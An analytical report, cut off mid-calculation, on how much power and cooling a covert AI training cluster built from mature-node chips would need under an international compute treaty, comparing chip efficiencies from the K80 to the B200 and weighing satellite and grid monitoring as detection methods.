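# Power and cooling needs of an AI training cluster built from older chips, and whether it could stay hidden

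## The claim and the quantities it depends on

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time. Developers create it through a training run, a calculation that thousands of specialised chips carry out together over weeks or months, usually in one data center. Engineers call these chips accelerators because they speed up the matrix arithmetic in neural networks, and Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference point. Only a handful of companies can make the best accelerators, in factories called fabs, which is why many proposals for an international agreement on AI start with the chips. If inspectors count chips as they leave the fab and track them to their data centers, the parties to the agreement know roughly who can train which models.

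*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of such a treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs, track every new AI chip from production onward, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Fabs would also be monitored. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures that include watching for the construction of new fabs, inspecting existing ones, and using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a closed fab is not operating. No states have signed such an agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that the US and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2026 that humans should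 stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but that neither side has explained how even that will work.

Suppose a treaty like this is in force and one state wants to train a frontier model anyway. It can't buy accelerators or make them where inspectors are watching, so it builds an undeclared fab and makes them there on a mature node, which here means the 28nm to 14nm generations of manufacturing technology that entered volume production in the first half of the 2010s. The chips are worse than an H100, so the state uses more of them.

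In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because such a fab would have to be too large and complex. That judgement doesn't fully apply here, because a mature-node fab doesn't need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies. It therefore avoids one of the tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain. A secret mature-node fab would still be a big industrial project, and inspectors might well find it. The analysis below assumes that the state has such a fab and covers what happens next.

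The claim is that a state gains very little by evading fab monitoring if it then has to train on older chips. Older chips use more electricity per operation, and a frontier training run takes an enormous number of operations, so the data center would draw enough power and give off enough heat for somebody to notice. If the claim is right, that is good news for treaty designers, because fab monitoring would not have to be perfect. Whether it is right depends on how much power the data center would draw, how much heat it would give off, and how much of either would be noticed.

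### Why older chips use more electricity

A process node is a generation of chip-making technology, named with a number of nanometres. A smaller number means a later generation, with more transistors in the same area. Decades ago the number roughly matched a real length on the chip, but it no longer does. The transistor gates on a 5nm chip, for example, are longer than five nanometres.

Each time a transistor switches, the circuit has to charge or discharge the transistor's gate and the wires attached to it. The energy for one full cycle is about C × V², where C is the capacitance (how much charge the gate and wires hold per volt) and V is the supply voltage. Older nodes use more energy because their larger transistors and longer wires raise C, and because they generally need a higher voltage. Lowering the voltage from 1.0 volts to 0.8 volts cuts the energy per cycle by 36%, even if the capacitance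 stays the same. Transistors also leak some current when they are off. Within the mature range, the flat transistors of the 28nm generation leak more than the upright, fin-shaped ones that chipmakers adopted around 16nm and 14nm.

The energy penalty of older chips depends on more than the process node. A chip with dedicated circuits for low-precision matrix arithmetic uses far less energy per operation than a general-purpose chip made on the same node, and a designer working on an old node today can use what the field has learned since that node was new. But a cluster of many weak chips has to move more data between them, which also takes energy.

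Almost all of this electricity ends up as heat. An aluminium smelter stores a good part of its electricity in the metal as chemical energy, but a data center makes no product that could carry energy away. The light leaving through its fibre-optic cables carries a trivial amount, and the motion of the air its fans push soon turns to heat. A site that draws 10 MW therefore has to move about 10 MW of heat to the outside air or to water, a process called heat rejection. Both the electricity going in and the heat coming out could reveal the site. A private generator would keep the site out of the utility's records, but it would add its own heat to the site's.

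### Power, energy and the other units

Power, measured in megawatts (MW), is the rate at which a cluster uses energy, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). If a training run needs 24,000 MWh, a state can draw 20 MW for 50 days or 10 MW for 100 days. Thermal cameras and power-line sensors respond to power, so the state can halve the load they are exposed to by using half as many chips for twice as long. Any estimate of the megawatts needed for a run of a given size therefore assumes a duration, even if the duration is unstated.

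IT power is what the computing equipment draws. Facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling, lighting and transformer losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so a site with 10 MW of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.3 draws 13 MW. Despite its name, PUE measures the building's overhead and not how much work the chips do, so a hall full of inefficient chips can have an excellent PUE.

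The work in a training run is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). No training run gets the full advertised peak speed out of its chips, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilisation is the share of that peak speed the run achieves. Chips still draw a good deal of power while they wait, so a run with low utilisation uses more electricity as well as taking longer.

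All of this folds into one figure, FLOP per joule at the meter: the useful training operations that a site gets for each joule of electricity entering it (a joule is one watt for one second). It equals the peak FLOP per joule of the computing equipment, times utilisation, divided by PUE. The load then follows:

facility power = total training operations ÷ (length of the run in seconds × FLOP per joule at the meter)

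The required power doubles if utilisation halves, and increases by a quarter if the PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.5. It increases tenfold if the chips are a tenth as efficient, and the whole claim depends on chip efficiency.

The last unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100. Many proposals and detection studies use it to measure cluster size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 MW. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. Both estimates are based on Nvidia's data sheet for its H100 server and come to between 1.0 and 1.3 kilowatts per chip, before adding the building's cooling. That conversion holds for real H100s, but 10,000 H100-equivalents made of 28nm chips would draw a good deal more than 10 MW for the same computing. Any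 rule of thumb about the smallest cluster an observer can find therefore needs restating in megawatts before it applies here.

### Who might be looking, and with what

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral verification, which a state can carry out without the other side's help, from cooperative verification, in which the other side takes an active part. This report uses the terms non-cooperative and cooperative monitoring. The difference between the two matters more than the choice of instrument.

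An international inspectorate relies on the host state's cooperation. It can ask for electricity bills and substation records, and under some proposals it can demand a visit at short notice. But the host state is also the suspect, and a government that has hidden a fab can presumably pressure its own electricity company to leave a customer out of the records.

A foreign intelligence service has no such access, but it has satellites, informants and perhaps stolen grid data. Harack and colleagues think unilateral methods can show broadly what another state is doing, such as investing in computing or power infrastructure, but are of limited use for learning what the computers are calculating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes national intelligence among its six layers of verification but calls its effectiveness unclear. It treats satellite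 images and open-source information as less robust supplements.

Independent researchers have the fewest resources, but they have done surprisingly well. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked for large sites whose owners weren't hiding them, whereas a secret site would leave no public permit.

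Remote sensing and energy monitoring recur in this literature as proposals for detection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes both as national technical means, an arms-control term for methods that need no permission from the country under suspicion. It says that commercial satellites able to resolve details smaller than a metre could pick out specialised cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. It calls infrared imaging "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers, since the heat of the chips is hard to mask. The paper supports these claims with precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what states tell it about their nuclear activities, and the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial images to reveal new tunnelling and drilling at China's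 Lop Nur test site. These cases are good evidence that satellite images reveal earthworks but weak evidence that they would reveal a data center's heat, and the paper gives no figure for the smallest data center that a thermal image would detect.

The energy monitoring that Wasil and colleagues describe would work either passively, with grid data that spies obtain, or actively, with devices that measure activity on the grid. The analyst estimates the FLOP performed at a site from the electricity reaching it, then compares the estimate with the permitted limit. Wasil and colleagues concede that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. The estimate also depends on the efficiency of the chips, which the analyst doesn't know in this scenario. An analyst who assumed H100s would overestimate the computing at a mature-node site, perhaps by several times. That error is harmless for raising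 suspicion, but it is a serious gap when trying to prove that a state broke a limit on FLOP.

It's also doubtful that energy monitoring belongs among the methods that need no permission. Koopmanschap and Barten, who take it to mean analyzing utility records, list it as requiring the utility's cooperation. Both classifications make sense, since the first assumes the data is stolen and the second that it is requested, but a treaty can rely only on requested data.

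Scher and Thiergart propose similar tools but expect less of them. They write that visual satellite images may reveal the construction of data centers, fabs and power plants, but probably can't distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may struggle to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Infrared images might help because a working data center could stay within a narrow temperature range all day. Surveillance of the grid and of off-grid generators could find sites with a large enough power draw. They rate both kinds of satellite monitoring as highly feasible within a year, assuming political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. They say they have low confidence in most of their ratings.

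In an appendix they go further and advise relying mainly on tracking chips, with searches for hidden data centers as a supplement. They point out that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think this is too little to be a useful sign of a hidden data center. A state could spread one training run over twenty such sites. The work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so the same training run would draw less power on newer chips.

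This argument is strong for smuggled H100s, but a secret fab weakens it in two ways. First, nobody can track chips from a factory that nobody knows about, which rules out chip tracking, the method Scher and Thiergart prefer. Second, they argue that improving chip efficiency makes clusters harder to detect by their power use, but the home-made chips would be less efficient. If these chips needed ten times the electricity per operation, to take an illustrative figure, each of those 6 MW sites would need 60 MW, or the state would have to find and staff ten times as many small sites.

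### What has to be true for the claim to hold

Observers who look for signs of power use detect a cluster by how much power it draws, not by how efficiently it uses that power. An inefficient cluster may still draw less power than a hospital if it carries out a modest training run over a long period. Each method of observation has a detection threshold, the facility power below which it can't distinguish a data center from ordinary buildings. For a method to detect a site, the site's load must exceed that threshold.

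An observer must also be able to distinguish the cluster's load from other loads. Data centers typically draw steady power day and night, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated buildings and continuous-process factories do too. In a country with hundreds of lawful data centers, an observer who correctly identifies a site as a data center must still work out whether it is an unlawful one.

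Somebody must also be able to observe it in time. Wasil and colleagues ask for warning signs that are "early and reliable", and by early they mean before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. A 100-day run must be detected before it ends, because after that the state has its model, a set of files small enough to carry out of the building by hand, and shutting down the data center won't take it back. Annual electricity statistics would come too late, but images of the construction site might give many months' notice if anyone is looking at the right place.

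## How much computing older chips deliver per unit of electricity

Nobody sells a modern AI accelerator made on a 28nm process, so analysts have to estimate how efficient one would be. One method uses the published speed and power figures for AI chips that companies made on mature nodes between about 2014 and 2018. Another starts with a modern chip like the H100 and uses published figures for how much power each new node saves to estimate what the chip would draw if it were rebuilt on an old node. The first method gives an enormous efficiency penalty for using an old node. The second gives a moderate one, which is closer to the truth because most of the older chips' inefficiency had little to do with their node.

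Chipmakers quote a peak speed in FLOP/s and a power limit in watts, and dividing the speed by the limit gives operations per joule. A chip that peaks at 100 trillion FLOP/s on 200 watts performs half a trillion operations per joule. The peak speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs smaller circuits and less energy, so a fair comparison uses the same number of bits for every chip. The ratios below are for 16-bit numbers except where noted, and they exclude power used by the server, network and cooling.

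### Chips from the mature-node years

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) compares two 28nm chips that Google ran in the same data centers. They were Nvidia's K80, a graphics processor that many researchers used at the time, and Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, the TPU v1. A K80 card carries two dies (separate pieces of silicon), each of which peaked at 2.8 trillion 32-bit operations per second within a 150-watt limit. The TPU v1 peaked at 92 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second within 75 watts, but it could only run finished models, not train them.

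Nvidia's P100 and V100 came two and three generations after the K80. Exxact's *A Brief Introduction of the New NVIDIA Tesla V100* lists the P100 at 10.6 trillion 32-bit operations per second. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled* describes the P100 as a 16nm chip with a 300-watt power limit that runs 16-bit arithmetic at twice the 32-bit rate. The 12nm V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, also within 300 watts, according to its white paper (NVIDIA, 2017).

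Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists the H100 at up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, which matches the 700-watt version found in large training clusters. The newest chip in the comparison is Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, last updated in November 2026, puts the B200's computation per watt at roughly three times that of the A100 of 2020. The server version of the A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second on 400 watts, or 0.78 trillion operations per joule, which puts the B200 at about 2.3 trillion.

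| Chip | Node | Peak speed, trillion operations per second | Power limit | Trillion operations per joule | Electricity per operation, H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia K80, one die (2014) | 28nm | 2.8 (32-bit) | 150 W | 0.019 | 75 |
| Google TPU v1 (2015) | 28nm | 92 (8-bit integer) | 75 W | 1.2 | 2.3 (both at 8 bits) |
| Nvidia P100 (2016) | 16nm | 21 | 300 W | 0.07 | 20 |
| Google TPU v2 (2017) | 16nm | 46 | 280 W | 0.16 | 9 |
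| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 12nm | 125 | 300 W | 0.42 | 3.4 |
| Google TPU v3 (2018) | 16nm | 123 | 450 W | 0.27 | 5 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 5nm | about 990 | 700 W | 1.4 | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 4nm | about 2,300 | about 1,000 W | 2.3 | 0.6 |

The K80's figure of 75 overstates its disadvantage. Google ran the card without its faster boost mode, and with boost the figure would be nearer 50. Comparing 32-bit with 16-bit arithmetic accounts for another factor of two. The power column also lists limits rather than measurements. Jouppi and colleagues measured 98 watts for a busy K80 die and only 40 watts for a busy TPU v1. Even with these caveats, chips from nearly the same nodes differ enormously in efficiency.

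### Design matters more than the node

The P100 and V100 make this clearest. Nvidia released them a year apart, with the same power limit, on 16nm and 12nm processes that are close relatives. Peak 16-bit speed still rose almost sixfold. Ordinary 32-bit speed went up by only about half, from 10.6 to 15.7 trillion operations per second, which is roughly what a somewhat better process and a tidier design would give. The rest of the 16-bit gain came from new matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. (NVIDIA advertises a twelvefold gain for training, but it gets there by comparing the V100's 16-bit speed with the P100's 32-bit speed.)

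Matrix units save energy by doing more arithmetic per fetch, since fetching two numbers takes much more energy than multiplying them. A conventional processor reads an instruction and its inputs, does a little arithmetic, and writes the result back. A tensor core takes in two 4×4 matrices and performs 64 multiplications and additions together, which spreads the energy used for fetching over many operations. The TPU v1 reuses data much more. Its matrix unit is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers that pass data to their neighbours, so a number read once can be used in up to 256 multiplications. Jouppi and colleagues chose this layout because reading a large on-chip memory takes much more power than arithmetic does.

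A good design can more than make up for an older node. AIwire (2017) compared the 28nm TPU v1 with Nvidia's P40, a newer chip from the same 16nm generation as the P100. The P40 peaked at 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 250 watts. On those figures, the TPU v1 did more than six times as much work per joule. Design had a smaller effect in Google's training chips. The TPU v3, released about a year after the TPU v2 and made on the same process, did about two-thirds more work per joule.

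The K80 and P100 are therefore poor guides to what a state could make today. Nvidia designed them for a wide range of scientific and graphics work, before its chips had matrix units. Engineers starting on a 28nm chip now would know from published papers that they should fill it with matrix units and leave out most of the rest. Designing the chip and writing its software would still be hard, but the 28nm process doesn't prevent either.

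### An H100 rebuilt on an old node

The other approach is to start from a modern chip and estimate how much power it would need with older transistors. *Defying Moore*, an article in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM* that argues for specialised AI chips at 12nm, includes a table of the relative power the same circuit uses at each node at the same clock speed. With 12nm set to 1, the circuit uses 1.29 at 16nm, 0.61 at 7nm, and 0.43 at both 5nm and 3nm. By these ratios, the logic in an H100, which is a 5nm chip, would use 2.3 times as much power at 12nm and 3 times as much at 16nm.

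The table stops at 16nm, so the step to 28nm relies on a figure advertised by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. TSMC said its improved 16nm process used up to 70% less power than its 28nm process at the same speed. A 70% reduction is a factor of 3.3, which brings the total penalty for 28nm to 10.

That number is probably too high, mainly because the power saving is quoted "at the same speed". A newer transistor can switch faster at the same voltage, or at the old speed on a lower voltage. Foundries (companies that make chips to other firms' designs) quote the two benefits separately, and a buyer can't have both in full. The power figure assumes that the buyer gives up all the extra speed, but real products take some of each benefit. Nvidia's 28nm K40 peaked at 5.04 trillion 32-bit operations per second on 235 watts. The 16nm P100 reached 10.6 trillion on 300 watts, at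 a much higher clock speed. Operations per joule rose by a factor of 1.65, half of what TSMC's figure suggests, and some of that gain must have come from the chip's design.

Foundry figures also describe logic, which shrinks well, unlike wires and memory. The energy needed to send a bit along a wire depends on the wire's length and the voltage. The largest chips have stayed about the same size (815 square millimetres for the V100 and 840 for the H100), so a signal crossing the whole chip travels about as far as it did before. The main memory sits on separate chips with their own manufacturing process, so moving the processor to another node barely affects how much power the memory uses.

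Suppose a quarter of the H100's power goes to memory, links between chips and other parts that wouldn't change much. This is an assumption, but a plausible one for a chip with fast memory. The penalty for the whole chip is then 0.25 plus 0.75 times the penalty for the logic:

| Node of the rebuilt chip | Penalty for the logic | Penalty for the whole chip |
|---|---|---|
| 12nm | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 16nm | 3.0 | 2.5 |
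| 28nm, with the gain from K40 to P100 | 5 | 4 |
| 28nm, with TSMC's advertised saving | 10 | 7.8 |

The TPU v1 can be used to check the 28nm rows, because it is a real 28nm chip with an efficient design. However, it was built for 8-bit integers, and training normally uses floating-point arithmetic. Jouppi and colleagues report that it runs at a quarter of its speed when both inputs have 16 bits. This would give about 0.3 trillion operations per joule, and the H100 does 4.6 times better. They also cite an estimate that an 8-bit integer multiplication can take a sixth of the energy of a 16-bit floating-point one. Dividing the TPU's efficiency by six gives 0.2 trillion operations per joule, and the H100 does about 7 times better. Both ratios fall within the range from 4 to 7.8.

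This is a rough check. The TPU v1 had slow memory and no fast links to other TPUs. A training chip would need fast memory and fast links, which would use more power. But Google designed the TPU v1 in a hurry (15 months from the start to working in data centers), and a second attempt would presumably be better. The two calculations also share almost no inputs, which makes the check stronger.

*Defying Moore* is much more optimistic. It describes Galileo, a 12nm chip that exists only in simulation. The version meant to compete with the H100 peaks at 590 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 350 watts, while the lower-power H100 card used for comparison peaks at 756 trillion on the same 350 watts. On those figures, Galileo needs only 1.3 times as much electricity per operation as the H100 card. The article also claims that Galileo would train a set of standard test models slightly faster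 than the H100, with three times the power efficiency.

The threefold claim deserves less weight than the peak figures. In the simulation, Galileo uses 0.53 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, about what it would use running constantly at full speed. The H100 uses 1.9 picojoules, about four times its full-speed figure, because graphics processors spend much of their time waiting when they run the small models in the test set. Frontier developers work hard to keep their chips busy, so the H100's real figure in a large run should be well below 1.9. Galileo has never run a real workload, and even in the simulation it does worse than the H100 at training BERT, an early language model and the test closest to a frontier run. The study also covers only single machines, whereas a frontier run depends on thousands of chips exchanging data.

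Still, the scaling calculation is right about the direction. The V100 needs 3.4 times as much electricity per operation as the H100, while the calculation gives a ratio of 2.0 for the V100's process node. The difference roughly reflects five years of design improvements, and a state starting now could get much of that benefit.

### Slower clocks, shorter numbers and weaker memory

An operator who cares more about electricity than speed can run the chips slowly. A lower clock speed allows a lower voltage, which cuts the energy used per operation. Two versions of the V100 show this on a small scale. Nvidia's *Tesla V100 Data Sheet* (2017) lists one at 120 trillion operations per second on 300 watts and the other at 112 trillion on 250 watts. The slower version is 7% slower but does 12% more operations per joule, although part of that gain may come from its slower links to other chips. The two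 H100 versions differ more, with the 350-watt card reaching about three-quarters of the 700-watt version's peak speed on half the power. A chip can't always hold its peak speed within its power limit, so the real difference in efficiency is probably smaller.

Running chips at a lower voltage suits a state that wants to hide a cluster, because it puts low power use ahead of getting the most work from each chip. A company that has paid tens of thousands of dollars per chip has the opposite priority and accepts the electricity bill. If the state's engineers save 36% of the energy by running at 0.8 volts instead of 1.0, and the clock speed has to fall by a third as a result, they need 1.5 times as many chips to finish in the same time. The secret fab then has to produce more chips, but the data center is harder to notice. The savings are limited because a slower chip leaks current for longer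 during each operation. This loss is greatest with 28nm transistors, which leak more.

Number formats, by contrast, increase the penalty for older chips, at least for chips that already exist. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's throughput. It says that common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can shrink little or no further. If a frontier developer trains in 8 bits on H100s and the state has V100-like chips that can't go below 16, the penalty doubles from 3.4 to about 7.

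But the number format is a design choice that doesn't depend on the node. The TPU v1 fitted 65,536 8-bit multipliers onto a 28nm chip in 2015. A state that designs its own chip could include 8-bit floating-point units, and perhaps 4-bit ones, and would get a similar benefit. *Defying Moore* notes that the H100 won on BERT by converting numbers to 8 bits, which a 12nm chip could also do. The doubling is therefore a much smaller risk for a state that designs a new chip than for one that copies an old one.

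Memory may be the harder problem. Modern accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it, according to Epoch AI. Processors made on older nodes can use these stacks, as the 16nm P100 and 12nm V100 did. But a state that can't buy accelerators probably can't buy the stacks either, and would have to make its own or use slower memory.

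Measurements in *Defying Moore* suggest how much training would slow down if memory were slower. When a V100 trains BERT, it spends 72% of the time on operations limited by its arithmetic speed and 25% on operations limited by its memory speed. With half the memory speed, that 25% would take twice as long and the whole run would take 1.25 times as long. With a quarter of the speed, the run would take 1.75 times as long. A chip saves little electricity while it waits for data. The TPU v1, for example, drew 28 watts when idle and 40 watts when busy. Slower memory would therefore lower utilisation and increase the electricity used per run, even though the chip's peak figures would stay the same.

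### A Chinese proposal for 14nm chips

Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and senior figure in the China Semiconductor Industry Association, claimed at an industry summit in November 2025 that China could match Nvidia's 4nm chips with 14nm logic and 18nm memory. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, he proposed bonding the memory directly on top of the logic, a technique called 3D hybrid bonding, to shorten the distance data travels. He said such chips could cut energy use by 85% compared with "traditional architectures" and bring costs down to 57%.

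The speech describes a design target and, as translated, contains no measurements, test results or chip power figures. TrendForce (2025), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports Wei as arguing only that such chips could approach the capabilities of Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* calls the design hypothetical and says there is no evidence that it exists.

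3DTested's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* gives only one speed for the chip, a claimed 120 trillion operations per second, and the headline figure comes without a number format. If it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the chip matches the V100 of 2017 and is about an eighth as fast as an H100. A state could still use eight such chips in place of each H100, but the electricity required would depend on how much power each chip draws, which nobody has published.

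The 85% saving is hard to judge because Wei doesn't name the chip he is comparing against. An 85% cut means 6.7 times as much work per joule. If the baseline is a P100, that would be about 0.5 trillion operations per joule, a third of the H100's efficiency. If it is a V100, the figure would be 2.8 trillion, twice the H100's. The P100 figure is believable, but the V100 figure would be remarkable for a 14nm process.

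Stacked memory alone can't save that much energy in a training run. Reading a bit from conventional memory takes around 5 picojoules, so a V100 reading at its full 900 gigabytes per second uses about 36 of its 300 watts for this. Eliminating that use entirely would save 12%. Stacking would help more when a chip runs a finished model for a few users at once, because the chip then does little arithmetic for each number it reads. It could also make up for a lack of high-bandwidth memory, which may be its main value to China. All this is a reason to take the optimistic end of the range seriously, but not to expect 14nm chips to be as efficient as the H100.

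### Older estimates and a moving target

Saif Khan and Alexander Mann made the case against older chips in a 2020 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. According to the summary on CSET's *AI Chips* page, older AI chips "incur huge energy consumption costs that quickly balloon to unaffordable levels", and their overall costs and slowdowns are at least ten times those of state-of-the-art chips.

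That tenfold figure compares the cost of buying and running chips over three years, as Khan (2020) explains in the short companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*. It isn't an estimate of the electricity penalty for a mature-node chip. Khan also counts anything at 16nm or below as state of the art, which includes half of the mature range. He credits AI-specific design with a further gain of 10 to 1,000 times over ordinary processors, which fits the evidence that design matters more than the node.

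Jones, whose company sells cost models to chipmakers, found in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020) that the CSET report's price for a 90nm wafer was too low and its price for a 5nm wafer was too high. Correcting both would make older nodes look more expensive relative to newer ones, but it wouldn't change how much electricity the chips use. A high price per chip also won't deter a government that is secretly breaking a treaty.

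Meanwhile, the best chips keep getting more efficient. Epoch AI found in October 2024 that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had been rising by 40% a year, which doubles it every two years. Its 2026 overview repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to about 29% a year, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measured whole systems and found a rise of 34% a year, almost all from more efficient chips. All these rates are lower than the 60% a year that Scher and Thiergart used.

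If new chips become 40% more efficient each year, a penalty of 5 relative to the latest chip grows to nearly 10 after two years. This growth doesn't by itself help inspectors, because a training run of a fixed size on the state's older chips uses the same amount of electricity whatever Nvidia sells that year. It matters only if the state is trying to keep up with developers elsewhere, whose runs grow as their chips improve. The H100 is therefore a better yardstick than the latest chip, since its efficiency doesn't change.

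### The penalty for a mature-node chip

By these estimates, a mature-node chip needs 2 to 10 times as much electricity per operation as an H100. The Blackwell B200 is about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100, so a mature-node chip needs about 3 to 16 times as much electricity per operation as a B200.

| Estimate | What the state has made | Trillion operations per joule | Penalty against H100 | Penalty against B200 |
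|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A very good modern design at 12nm or 14nm | 0.7 | 2 | 3 |
| Central | A good modern design at 28nm, or a mediocre one at 14nm or 16nm | 0.28 | 5 | 8 |
| High | A 28nm chip with the full penalty that foundry figures imply, or a mediocre 28nm design | 0.14 | 10 | 16 |

The low estimate uses the scaling calculation's result without adjustment and gives little weight to Galileo's 1.3, since nobody has built that chip. A state could get below 2 by running a good 14nm chip slowly, if its fab could supply enough of them. The central estimate lies between the 28nm results from scaling and from the TPU v1, and matches what Google achieved with the TPU v3 at 16nm. The high estimate allows for some inefficiency from an inexperienced design team. The range excludes the P100's factor of 20 and the K80's 75 because a state would do that badly only if it ignored what chip designers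 have published since 2017.

All three estimates assume that the state and the frontier developer use the same number format. If the state's chips handle only 16-bit numbers while the developer trains in 8 bits, each penalty doubles, and the central estimate rises to 10 against the H100 and about 16 against the B200.

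## From the size of a training run to megawatts

A site built from chips that use five times as much electricity per operation as an H100 could need 5 MW or 5 GW, depending on how many operations the state wants to perform and how long it is willing to wait. Published estimates for well-known training runs differ by a factor of more than 20, and the limits in proposed treaties differ by a factor of 1,000.

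### Which run to match

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (21 followed by 24 zeros) to train. Epoch AI worked this out from the training hardware and the length of the run, and labels the estimate low-precision. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 24 times as much. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

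Some of the closed models released in 2026 probably took more compute than Grok 4. Their developers don't disclose how much they used, and Epoch has not published an estimate above Grok 4's for any of them. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nesov informally estimates about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest 2026 models, a figure that rests on many assumptions. Epoch's long-run trend is a fivefold increase each year, which would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year after Grok 4.

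A 2026 training run may use less compute than the trend suggests, because a company that trains a much larger model has to take chips away from its other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate that one such run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. A reasonable assumption for a 2026 run is 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the compute used to train Grok 4.

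All of these numbers are rough. Epoch sometimes infers a model's training compute from its test scores, and when it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch's data, puts it at about 4 × 10²⁶, about six times as much.

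The same page puts GPT-5 at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a sixth of its figure for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 came later and is the stronger model, so if both figures are right, OpenAI got more ability from much less compute. Developers keep finding ways to do this, such as sparse models, which use only some of their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each word. Nesov estimates that using one parameter in eight helps about as much as tripling the training compute of a model that uses all of them.

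The later a state cheats, the more this progress helps it. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third, the secret data center can also be a third of the size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a treaty would have to keep lowering its compute limits. Partly for this reason, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research into better training algorithms. But a state that has already built a secret fab would probably ignore the research restrictions too.

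Koopmanschap and Barten compared four proposals for numerical caps on the size of a training run, which differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Al Ramiah and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthony Aguirre sets it at 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the compute used to train Grok 4, as do Miotti and colleagues. Both of these proposals would also require a licence for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP.

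Grok 4's training run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is the most useful example because it is the largest with a published estimate. The power required is proportional to the FLOP, so the result is easy to convert to other runs.

### The calculation for H100s

The facility power is the training FLOP divided by the length of the run in seconds and by the FLOP per joule at the meter. For a given chip, that last figure is:

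FLOP per joule at the meter = (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation) ÷ (server power per chip in watts × PUE)

The server power per chip includes the chip and its share of everything else in the server, such as ordinary processors, fans and network cards. For the H100, Nvidia's data sheet gives about 1.3 kilowatts, including 700 watts for the chip. The chip's peak speed is about 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

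Utilisation is harder to estimate. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) cites 48% for BLOOM, an open language model trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips. Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate the cost of training runs. A secret cluster would probably do worse because it would have far more chips than BLOOM used, slower memory and a less experienced team. The calculation therefore assumes 35%.

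Cottier and colleagues use a PUE of 1.1 for the biggest technology companies and 1.25 for everyone else. A value of 1.2 is reasonable for a competent operator, but it is at the low end of the range Epoch AI finds for large AI sites, where total facility power is 20% to 50% above IT power.

With these inputs, a 100-day run on H100s works out as follows:

1. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. To finish in that time, the cluster has to perform 5.8 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP every second.
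2. One H100 at 35% utilisation contributes 347 trillion FLOP/s, so the run needs about 167,000 of them.
3. Each H100 adds 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56 kilowatts to the site's load. Dividing 347 trillion by 1,560 watts gives 222 billion FLOP per joule at the meter.
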